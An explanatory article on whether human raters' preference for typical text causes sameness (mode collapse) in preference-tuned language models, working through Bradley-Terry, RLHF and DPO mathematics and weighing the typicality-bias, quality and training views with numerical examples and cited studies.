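# Typicality bias in human preference data as a cause of sameness in language model outputs

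## How human ratings train a language model, and what counts as typical text

Some researchers think the people who judge language model outputs have a typicality bias, meaning that they pick the more familiar and conventional of two equally good texts. Language models write by predicting what comes next, and developers tune them on large numbers of these judgments before release. If the judgments favor conventional text, the tuned models may too. This is one proposed explanation for the common complaint that chatbots keep giving the same few answers.

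Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, documented this sameness by asking ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes they collected, 25 jokes made up more than 90%, and four accounted for about half. The most frequent, about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times.

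*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the typicality bias hypothesis and illustrates sameness in model outputs with the request "tell me a joke about coffee". Five attempts produce the same pun, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Following that request through the stages of training shows where human taste affects the output.

### From many jokes to one

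Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a quiz. A base model can also produce many different jokes about coffee. Those in Zhang and colleagues' illustration include the mugging, a latte that goes to therapy and a cold brew that took a gap year to find itself. Each joke has some probability, so sampling repeatedly produces a variety of them.

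Post-training is the whole process that turns this base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers and so learns to respond to a request for a joke with a joke. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, used about ten thousand examples at this stage.

Next, the developers draw two responses to the same prompt from the SFT model and show them to a human rater. Say that A is the mugging and B is the cold brew. The rater picks the one they prefer, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training on it. Each record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Many thousands of these records make up a set of preference data.

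As Lambert points out, a record like that shows only that the rater liked one response better than the other, not that the chosen response was right or even good. It also leaves out the rater's reason. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that the scores models learn from such data likewise reflect which response people preferred but not why. A rater who picked the mugging because it was funnier and one who picked it because they had heard it before leave identical records, and most of the dispute over typicality bias is about how to tell those two raters apart.

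To train on these choices, developers convert them into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that the rater picks A. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every response's reward changes nothing. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from raters' choices. If 60% of raters prefer the mugging to the cold brew, the mugging's reward is about 0.41 higher.

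A reward model learns to produce these scores. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. It can then score jokes that no rater has seen.

In the last step of the classic recipe, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Pushed too far, this produces rubbish that happens to score well. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty, and maximise

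average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average difference between a response's log probability under the tuned model and under the starting model, taken over responses from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. A larger weight β keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model but limits how much tuning can increase reward.

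The exact solution to this objective is a model that gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, uses this relation to train on the preference data without a separate reward model.

When β is small, the exponential greatly amplifies mild preferences. Suppose that the mugging and the cold brew were the only two coffee jokes, that the starting model told each half the time, and that raters preferred the mugging 60 to 40. With β at 1, the tuned model tells the mugging joke 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1, it tells that joke about 98% of the time. Similarly, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the optimal RLHF model nearly always uses the same one of two synonyms, even when people have no strong preference between them.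 Any slight but consistent preference would have this effect, whatever the raters' reason for it.

Real training recipes now include more stages than this sketch. In Lambert's account of practice up to 2026, preference tuning is used alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in some models, a final stage that merges the skills of several specialised models into one. Each of these other stages could also narrow the range of what a model writes.

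### Mode collapse

The mode of a distribution is its most probable value. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few responses when many would be acceptable. A model that repeats the same few jokes about coffee has collapsed, because many others would be passable, but a model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not, because no other answer is correct.

It is harder to settle how much variety a model should show. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's outputs with a target set of texts and counts it as mode collapse only if the outputs resemble one another more than the target texts do. By that standard, collapse is common but not inevitable, because some combinations of model and dataset gave outputs more varied than the target. Somebody still has to choose the target for jokes or stories, and the target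 for a chatbot that serves millions of people might reasonably be more varied than any one comedian's work.

Collapse is also invisible in any single output. The mugging pun is a decent joke the first time. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers see the reward rise and individual outputs score well during training, but the loss of variety shows up only in measurements across many outputs, which standard training runs mostly leave out. The rater in the pipeline above is in a similar position, because they compare only two jokes at a time and are never asked to judge the same joke repeated 140 times.

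### How to measure whether a text is typical

Typicality here means how expected a text is. Researchers usually measure it by the text's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives the text. A base model is trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, so it should give high probability to text that resembles that writing.

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities. Because products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, researchers add the logarithms instead. A token with probability 1 adds 0 to the sum, and any less probable token adds a negative number.

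Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, print the values for some real sentences, taken from solutions to mathematics problems and scored by a small base model. One of them reads "But again, only some cases are covered." Its eight values are

−6.69, −4.38, −2.46, −0.96, −1.29, −0.81, −0.11, −0.53

The opening "But" was a surprise, with a probability of roughly one in 800, and the later tokens were much easier to foresee. The eight numbers add up to −17.23, the total log-likelihood. Dividing by eight gives −2.15, the per-token log-likelihood. Another sentence in the same set also opens with "But again" and runs on for 67 tokens:

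| Sentence | Tokens | Total log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | −17.23 | −2.15 |
| Long | 67 | about −27.5 | −0.41 |

The short one is more typical by the total, but the long one is much more typical by the average.

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so extra length can only lower a response's total or leave it unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises this as a hazard in preference tuning. The average per token, however, tends to rise with length. Wang and colleagues found that the first token of a step in a solution is usually the hard one to predict, so it has less effect on the average when the step is longer. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern within whole responses, where log-probabilities rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. Later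 tokens are easier to predict because more context precedes them.

Raters' well-known preference for long answers complicates research on whether they prefer typical text. An analyst who uses the average log-probability per token could mistake a preference for length for a preference for typical text. With the total log-probability, the same raters would seem to prefer unexpected text. Zhang and colleagues use the total in their formula for reward, which adds a typicality term to true quality, and the average in their main test on human ratings. A finding that raters prefer likelier text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unit the analyst used and whether the analysis accounted for length.

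Even after controlling for length, log-likelihood is only a proxy for typicality. It depends on the base model and the prompt, and it rises with several features of a text, including correct grammar, common words, staying on the subject and matching a text that appeared many times in the training data. The mugging pun may well score highly for that last reason. All 25 of the favourite jokes in Jentzsch and Kersting's collection already circulated widely, and an ordinary web search finds them word for word.

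### Three claims, and three views of them

Discussions of typicality bias often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that raters favour typical text is about correlation. Anyone with a preference dataset and a base model can check it by counting how often the response raters chose is also the one to which the model assigns a higher probability.

To show that quality does not explain raters' preference for typical text, an analyst has to compare equally good responses, which is hard because quality has no agreed measure. Zhang and colleagues compare responses with equal ratings for correctness and still find a preference for the more likely one. But two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, tone or relevance, and a rater may have good reason to care about any of these.

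*Raters' preference for typical text causes mode collapse.* Even if the bias is proven, it might be a minor contributor, because tuning readily exaggerates any small preference. Testing this claim requires changing the preference data, keeping the rest of training fixed and seeing whether variety returns. Measurements taken between training stages are suggestive at best. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of one open model, Tülu 3, to continue poems, and scored how much the results differed in meaning, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference tuning, so the larger drop came before the model had trained on any preference data. Raters' bias may still have contributed to that drop, because much of Tülu 3's SFT data came from other companies' finished assistants, which had themselves been through preference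 tuning.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of why AI-written stories reuse the same names, credits earlier work with identifying typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse. It then cites work that attributes the problem to the preference-tuning algorithm, the templates that mark the turns of a chat, and a batch of stories in one model's training data. All of these may contribute. But treating typicality bias as an established root cause means accepting all three claims behind it, and the published evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

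The main positions in the dispute differ over which claims to accept:

- The typicality bias view, which Zhang and colleagues defend, accepts all three: raters reward conventional text for its own sake, and tuning amplifies this until a few responses crowd out the rest.
- The quality view accepts the correlation and rejects the second claim, holding that conventional text is often clearer, more accurate or better suited to the request, so that raters who choose it are mostly judging well.
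- The training view can grant that raters are biased and still reject the third claim, because it traces most of the sameness to other parts of training, such as the example answers in SFT or, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, the practice of maximising average reward at all.

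## The view that raters' taste for typical text causes sameness

Before *Verbalized Sampling* appeared in October 2025, most explanations of mode collapse blamed tuning methods. Some researchers pointed to reward models too crude to capture varied tastes, others to optimisation that favours majority preferences. Zhang and colleagues, who presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, call typicality bias a "fundamental, pervasive data-level driver" of collapse. They argue that the bias is already present in raters' choices before any model trains on them.

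Their main argument is a short derivation. They start with a formula for what a biased rater rewards, then work out how a model tuned on that reward would behave.

### What a biased rater rewards

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

reward r(x, y) = true utility + α × total log-likelihood + noise

The true utility, r_true(x, y), is how well the response does what the prompt asked. The total log-likelihood is the logarithm of π_ref(y | x), the probability the base model assigns to the whole response. The weight α sets how much familiarity counts. The noise, ε(x), depends only on the prompt, as when raters score every joke about coffee generously.

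The Bradley-Terry formula shows how often raters would choose the more probable of two texts for a given α. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but one is four times as probable under the base model. With α at 0, raters pick the more probable joke half the time. They pick it about 53% of the time with α at 0.1, about 64% at 0.4, and 80% at 1, which matches the base model's odds of four to one.

### What tuning does with that reward

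With the base model as the starting model, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the exact solution to the tuning objective is the target distribution

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. The proof in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, rearranges the objective into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and this target. That divergence is smallest when the two are identical, so the best possible tuned model is the target itself.

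The next step is to put the biased reward into this solution. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

e^(r/β) = e^(r_true/β) × e^((α/β) log π_ref) × e^(ε/β)

The middle factor is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already in the solution gives π_ref to the power 1 + α/β. The noise factor is the same for every response to the prompt and also appears in Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is

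π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the base model's probabilities enter the solution unchanged. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence. Two responses with equal rewards have equal evidence, so their odds relative to each other do not change. Tuning with a KL penalty, if it reaches the exact solution, therefore does not by itself reduce variety among equally good answers.

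Any α above zero sharpens the distribution, because raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes the large ones larger relative to the small ones. Lowering β, which loosens the KL penalty, sharpens it further.

### Why ties matter most

When a question has one right answer, the utility term dominates. As the capital of France, "Paris" has so much higher utility than "Lyon" that a small bonus for familiar wording hardly matters. But equally good jokes have the same utility, so that term cancels and only the typicality term, π_ref^γ, separates them. Zhang and colleagues call typicality a "tiebreaker" and expect many such ties in creative writing and in simulations of how people behave.

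Suppose the base model produces four equally good coffee jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For γ = 2, squaring these gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The first joke's new probability is therefore 0.16/0.30, or about 53%. For γ = 5, it is about 79%.

| Joke | No bias (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 19% |
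| Third | 20% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

Even a weak preference for typical text can produce these numbers. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses a β of 0.1 by default, and at that setting an α of 0.4 gives a γ of 5. Raters with that α would choose the first joke over the second only 53% of the time, a preference too slight to notice by watching one rater.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the ties need not be exact, and the allowable difference in quality can be calculated. With no bias and β at 0.1, the model would tell the fourth joke as often as the first if unbiased raters preferred the fourth 53% of the time. With α at 0.4, they would have to prefer it two times in three, so an unusual joke can still win, but only if it is clearly better.

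Tuning amplifies any slight but consistent preference. A preference for typical text always favours the joke that the base model is already most likely to produce, whereas small preferences unrelated to typicality would sometimes favour the fourth joke and partly undo the base model's lean towards the first. The preference for typical text might also explain why models from different companies give similar answers. In a web article about the paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all answering with the same coffee joke. Base models that learned from much the same public text probably rank the same joke first, though training assistants on similar example answers could also lead them to give the same answers.

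The derivation predicts total collapse only as γ becomes very large. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a joke about cars, all five answers were the same pun about a fork in the road. But in the four-joke example, even a γ of 5 would produce five identical answers only about 30% of the time. Sameness that complete needs either stronger sharpening or a base model that already strongly favored one joke.

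### Sharpening whole responses

Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities for each next token. The comparison is loose because the effect they derive sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening token by token gives a different result.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers, where each token is a or b. The base model gives aa a probability of 0.54, ab 0.06, and ba and bb 0.20 each, so 40% of answers start with b. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers cuts that share to 21%, while the matching temperature setting cuts it only to 31%. Squaring whole-answer probabilities lowers the share more because answers that start with b are split evenly between two continuations, so neither answer is very probable on its own.

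Jokes should behave similarly. If the base model tells one joke 40% of the time, in four equally likely wordings, and another 30% of the time, always in the same words, then at γ = 2 the second joke becomes more than twice as common as the first (0.3² = 0.09 against 4 × 0.1² = 0.04). If the derivation is right, stock puns with a fixed wording become more common relative to jokes that people tell in their own way, and a user cannot exactly reverse the effect by turning the temperature up.

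### Why a perfect reward model would not help

Zhang and colleagues depart from the older views by concluding that bias in the preference data may drive mode collapse "even with a perfect reward model and optimization process". Here, a perfect reward model is one that reproduces the raters' choices exactly. It would learn the familiarity bonus along with true utility, since both affected the choices, and a more accurate model would only learn the bonus more faithfully. A reward model that scored true utility alone would avoid the problem, but the preference data does not record true utility separately. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, so it inherits the same bias.

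Collecting more ratings would not remove a shared bias either, because only raters' individual errors average out. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, showed this with simulated raters. They ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and made the sixty raters favour certain names. The model started out balanced, but after DPO it put a probability of 0.96 on the favoured kind of name. This shows how tuning amplifies a shared bias, but it does not measure how strong real raters' taste for typical text is.

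Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone cannot distinguish a feature that makes responses better from one that every rater is equally biased towards, because both produce the same votes. This complicates the case for the typicality bias view, since estimating α from raters' choices requires an independent measure of utility. Zhang and colleagues therefore match responses on correctness before they estimate α.

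The paper makes a weaker claim than its web article. The article says that the bias "will still lead to mode collapse", where the paper says "may", and the paper's discussion of earlier work says typicality bias makes the algorithmic causes worse. The cautious version fits the mathematics better. Any positive α sharpens the distribution, but with a γ of 1.05 the first joke's share would rise by less than a percentage point.

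### What the derivation assumes

The result depends on four assumptions: that training reaches the optimum, that α is the same for all raters and prompts, that familiarity simply adds to utility, and that log-likelihood measures familiarity.

Real training may not reach the optimum. The proof assumes the tuned model can take any distribution, but as Korbak and colleagues note, the target may be one that no real language model can represent. If training merely stopped early, the model would usually end up between the base model and the target, with less sharpening than γ implies. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses tuning with pass-or-fail rewards, argues that when the ideal distribution is out of reach, a small β pushes training towards ever fewer valid outputs. Dropping the assumption that training reaches the optimum therefore does not restore variety,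 and it means that a model could collapse even if its raters had no taste for typical text.

Raters surely differ in how much they like familiar text. A tuned model has no information about who will judge its output, so it can learn only the part of a bias that raters share, as Ferrara and colleagues show. Disagreement would protect variety only if the raters who like unusual text roughly cancelled out the rest. Differences between prompts are a bigger concern for the theory, because the same person might want a conventional letter of condolence and an unconventional joke. Where α is negative, γ falls below 1 and tuning makes outputs more varied. With α at −0.05 and β at 0.1, for example, the first joke's share drops from 40% to 33%. An average α measured mostly on factual questions is weak evidence about jokes, where ties are probably most common.

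Adding a bonus to utility implies that good and bad jokes gain equally from being familiar, and that each doubling of a joke's probability adds the same reward. Raters may not judge jokes this way. If they only marked down jokes they found strange, all reasonably familiar jokes would get the same bonus, and tuning would make the strangest jokes less likely without changing the relative odds of the others. If they liked moderately familiar jokes best, the joke that tuning favoured most might not be the one the base model was most likely to produce.

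The most serious difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues estimated α, at around 0.6, from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the total. If raters do respond to the average, the exponent for a response of n tokens becomes 1 + α/(βn). If the four jokes are each twenty tokens long and β is 0.1, γ is about 1.3, whereas the original formula gives 7 with the same α. The first joke's share would still rise, but only from 40% to about 44%, instead of to 88%.

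The formula also uses the base model twice, as the starting point for tuning and as the measure of familiarity. But developers usually start preference tuning from the SFT model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* describes. The solution is then the SFT model's probability times the base model's probability to the power α/β, times the utility term. If the jokes have the same order of probability under both models, the bias still sharpens the distribution. If the orders differ, the bias can flatten it. For example, if the SFT model reversed the order, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the tuned model would tell the jokes 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the time when α equals β. A complete reversal is unlikely, but the example shows that a taste for typical text does not always reduce variety.

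Log-likelihood is also related to quality, not only to familiarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls when its likelihood is very high or very low, and that text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent. Zhang and colleagues restrict their argument to meaningful responses because, they argue, a well-trained model rarely produces nonsense. But smaller faults, such as a clumsy phrase or a punchline that does not quite follow, can still make a response both less probable and worse. A rater who picks the likelier of two jokes may therefore be reacting to a fault in the other joke rather than favoring familiar text.

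## The view that a preference for conventional text tracks quality

On the quality view, raters who pick the more likely of two responses are mostly reacting to real differences in quality, so a separate preference for familiar text isn't needed to explain their choices.

### Why the likelier response is often the better one

Researchers who build language models have long assumed that more probable text is better. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) attributes this assumption to the idea that likelier text should be more like human writing, so people should judge it to be better.

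The assumption that more probable text is better fails for the most probable text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compares human writing with the output of beam search, a method that looks for highly probable text, and finds that the human writing is much less probable per token. Models give high probability to text that repeats itself in a loop, while people avoid stating the obvious. But developers usually sample the responses that raters see instead of searching for the most probable ones. The quality view therefore requires only that the less probable of two sampled responses is more often the flawed one.

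*Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes an attempt to produce less predictable but still good stories with the small open model Zephyr. Asking the model for an improbable story did not work and, if anything, made the results slightly more predictable. Raising the sampling temperature did lower predictability, but in one of the resulting stories a river was shown on a map and then described as missing from it. Selecting the less predictable of the model's ordinary stories also produced some with broken plots. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is very small, and the researchers chose half of the pairs as extreme cases. Still, a rater who made the same choices would have had good reasons for most of them.

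Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, studied single expressions instead of whole stories. They had 26 professional writers read passages of fiction, some from the *New Yorker* and some by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, and record whether each expression made sense, fitted its context and seemed original. The researchers also measured how rare each expression's wording was in the models' training text. In OLMo-2's passages, each standard deviation of extra rarity cut the odds that an expression fitted its context by about 38%. In the human passages, rarity made no difference. Rare wording can therefore be a sign of a mistake in a model's text, which is mostly what raters read, even though it is not a fault in itself. Both models are well behind today's best, so the link may be weaker in current assistants.

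Common wording did not rule out originality either. About a quarter of the expressions that the writers judged creative were less rare than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here". The writers judged only about 9% of the rarest expressions creative, but they found few expressions of any kind original, and rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative.

Defenders of the quality view can also answer complaints about lost variety by arguing that much of a base model's variety is worthless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and counted only programs that ran without errors and behaved differently from one another. By this count, preference-tuned models produced more variety than base models or SFT models. Their working programs were more alike, but they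 produced so many more of them that the number of distinct programs was still higher. However, the typicality bias view is about the loss of variety among good outputs, which the study also found.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports a starker tradeoff between diversity and quality. The base version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, produced text about three times as varied as the tuned version did, but the tuned version scored about six times as high for quality. However, the quality score was a reward from another language model, which may also be biased toward conventional text.

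### What readers gain from easy text

When two responses are equally correct, ease of reading is a good reason to prefer one. Researchers at MIT gave 105 US attorneys contract excerpts in legalese and in plain English, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. The attorneys understood and remembered the plain versions better. A second group of attorneys rated the plain versions higher in quality and no less enforceable. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, patients rated medical reports higher when ChatGPT had simplified them, across five types of document. When raters choose the clearer of two correct explanations, their choice helps the user, but the main test by Zhang and colleagues could count it towards typicality bias.

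But easy text isn't always typical. A base model trained on thousands of contracts may well give legalese a higher probability than plain English. If so, the attorneys preferred the less typical version. Ease also matters more for some purposes than others. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites a study in which the more readable literary works were less successful, perhaps because complex ideas need harder prose.

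Another defence of raters is that developers build assistants to give people answers they like, so if people like familiar jokes, a model that tells familiar jokes works as intended. On this view, the familiarity bonus in Zhang and colleagues' formula is part of true utility rather than a bias. A critic who rejects this view needs some way of judging preferences other than by what people choose.

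### Three standards for calling a preference a bias

By one standard, a preference is a bias if the rater would withdraw it after learning what caused it. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, but not the yellow ones, which were hard to read. Few people would defend a belief because the ink was dark, so this is a clear case of bias by that standard.

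Jokes are harder to classify. If raters learned that the coffee mugging pun seemed funnier only because they had heard it before, one might withdraw the choice and another might say they enjoy an old joke. The withdrawal standard allows for both answers, but it is difficult to apply. Ordinary preference data records only the original choice, and people often cannot tell what influenced it, so a researcher would have to vary the suspected cause, show that choices changed with it, and then ask the raters whether they stood by their choices.

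An alternative is to call a rater preference a bias if experts do not share it. This makes sense where training helps people notice faults and merits that others miss. The preference for plain contracts would not count as a bias, since attorneys share it. The expert standard is less convincing for everyday requests, because users may reasonably want something different from what experts admire.

The remaining standard is benefit to users. By this standard, a preference is a bias if following it serves users badly over many uses. This fits the purpose of an assistant best, but it requires the most evidence, because someone has to track users over time and measure what they understood, made or enjoyed.

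Whether a preference for simple headlines tracks quality depends on which of these standards is used. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed about 30,000 experiments in which the *Washington Post* and the website Upworthy tried out different headlines for the same story. Readers clicked slightly more often on the simpler ones. In a follow-up, 524 members of the public also recognised phrases from simple headlines better a few minutes later, scoring 1.23 against 0.80 for complex headlines on a scale where 0 means guessing. Professional writers, including journalists, neither preferred the simple headlines nor read them more carefully.

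The public's preference is a bias when judged by the expert standard, but this evidence suggests it is not when judged by benefit to users, because readers took in more of what they preferred. Most readers would probably also stand by their choice, since being easier to read is a respectable reason for choosing a headline. However, recognising a phrase after a few minutes is only a modest benefit, and the experiment did not follow readers through months of headlines in the same plain style.

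### Novelty and value

For creative writing, the quality view can draw on the definition of creativity that most psychologists use. Runco and Jaeger wrote in 2012, "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Abraham (2023), who quotes them in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, explains that other researchers use "usefulness", "value" or "fit" in place of "effectiveness". Early researchers insisted on this second requirement because rare ideas can also come from ignorance, randomness or delusion.

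Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, turn the definition into a formula. They score value and originality from 0 to 1 and combine them as

creativity = value^a × originality^b, with a + b = 1

Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a zero for either makes the creativity score zero. Kim and Runco's examples are an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal. With equal weights, the formula is the square root of the product of value and originality. A bizarre joke with an originality of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 scores 0.3, while a joke with 0.5 for each scores 0.5. A simple average would give both jokes 0.5.

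Raters who find a response novel but worthless are therefore right to reject it, even when asked to pick the more creative response. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, one small AI judge mistakenly favored this kind of novelty. When asked which of two texts was more creative, it chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time.

But a stock pun like the mugging joke, with a value of 0.9 and an originality of 0.1, also scores only 0.3 under this definition. The definition therefore justifies rejecting an unusual joke that fails, but not calling a stock joke more creative than an unusual one that works. A rater asked only to pick the better joke may still reasonably choose by value alone.

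Some scholars doubt that raters can separate novelty from value. Abraham cites Weisberg, who would drop value from the definition of creativity because judgments of value change over time, and Brandt, who argues that novelty in the arts sometimes creates the value. If Brandt is right, a rater who dismisses a strange poem as new but worthless may have missed that its novelty makes it good.

Originality also depends on what people compare the work with. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that people can judge novelty only relative to a history, and that the standard definition does not specify whose. A rater who has never heard the mugging pun can honestly call it original even if a user is hearing it for the fifth time.

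### One rating, many uses

The single-exposure argument against the quality view is that a rater sees a response once, while users may see the same response many times. Sound judgments about each one can therefore produce a poor collection of responses.

Suppose the mugging pun is worth 10 points to someone hearing it for the first time, four other coffee jokes are worth 9 each, and any joke is worth 2 when repeated. Raters should choose the pun over any of the others every time. A user who asks for five jokes gets 18 points from hearing the pun five times, but 46 from hearing all five jokes. The raters made no mistake and had no bias towards familiar text. The loss comes from tuning, which can turn a slight preference for the pun into a near-certainty that the model will tell it.

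*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) shows how often users might meet the same ideas. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of that similarity comes from the shared subject. Switching models would not help much, because answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues worry that repeated exposure will make people think more alike, but they did not measure the effect on people.

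A defender of the quality view could argue that few people ask for a coffee joke five times, and that someone who asks once should get the best one. This argument is fair for a joke told in private, but weaker for a wedding speech, a company name or a competition entry, where people want something that others do not already have. Such requests are not rare, since brainstorming was involved in 15% of the about 26,000 open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues collected from real users. For many other requests, repetition is harmless or even desirable. For example, a user who asks twice about the safe dose of a medicine should get the same answer both times.

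The single-exposure argument therefore limits the quality view but does not refute it. Even if raters choose well between two responses, developers may be wrong to infer that a model should give the winning response every time. The argument does not support the typicality bias view either, because the choices of unbiased raters could lead to the same poor collection of responses. Teaching raters to resist familiar text would not fix the problem, since they were never asked about repetition.

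A rater who sees a response only once could also misjudge it, which would be more damaging to the quality view. Colin quotes a passage in which Proust compares an original painter to an oculist, whose treatment is not always pleasant but changes how the patient sees. Proust's example is Renoir, whom the public took decades to recognise as a great artist. If some unusual poems or stories likewise improve on a second reading, raters who see them once will undervalue them. Researchers could check this by asking the same raters to choose again after spending more time with both texts.

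## The view that sameness comes mainly from other parts of training

The typicality bias view and the quality view both attribute sameness to raters' choices. On the training view, raters' reasons matter much less, because tuning on almost any shared preference can make a model give the preferred kind of answer nearly every time, and some models lose most of their variety before they train on preferences.

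### How a 55 to 45 split becomes 55 to 1

Suppose the starting model gives responses A and B equally often, and 55% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is then higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how such a gap carries over to the tuned model. If training reaches the exact solution, the odds of A against B are

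log(tuned odds) = log(starting odds) + (reward of A − reward of B) / β

The starting odds are even, so the first term is zero. At a β of 0.05, the second term is about 4, and e^4 is about 55. The tuned model therefore gives A about 55 times for every B.

| β | Tuned odds of A against B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 500 million to 1 | almost 100% |

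The result is the same whether the 55% found A more familiar, clearer or just longer.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model virtually ignores what a minority of raters prefer. With no KL penalty, even a 51 to 49 split would make the model give the majority's choice every time. Korbak and colleagues had objected in 2022 that the standard reinforcement learning objective leads to collapse. A perfect reward model would not prevent it, because the amplification happens after reward modeling. Real reward models often overfit their data, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so the actual amplification could be larger or smaller than in the table.

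A strong KL penalty, however, preserves any lean in the starting model. Suppose the starting model favours A by 99 to 1, but 70% of raters prefer B. At a β of 1, the tuned model still gives A about 98% of the time. At a β of 0.1, it gives B about 98% of the time. It gives both equally often only at a β of about 0.18. Adjusting β therefore mostly changes which response dominates. Such lopsided starting odds are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, it usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because the responses differed in length.

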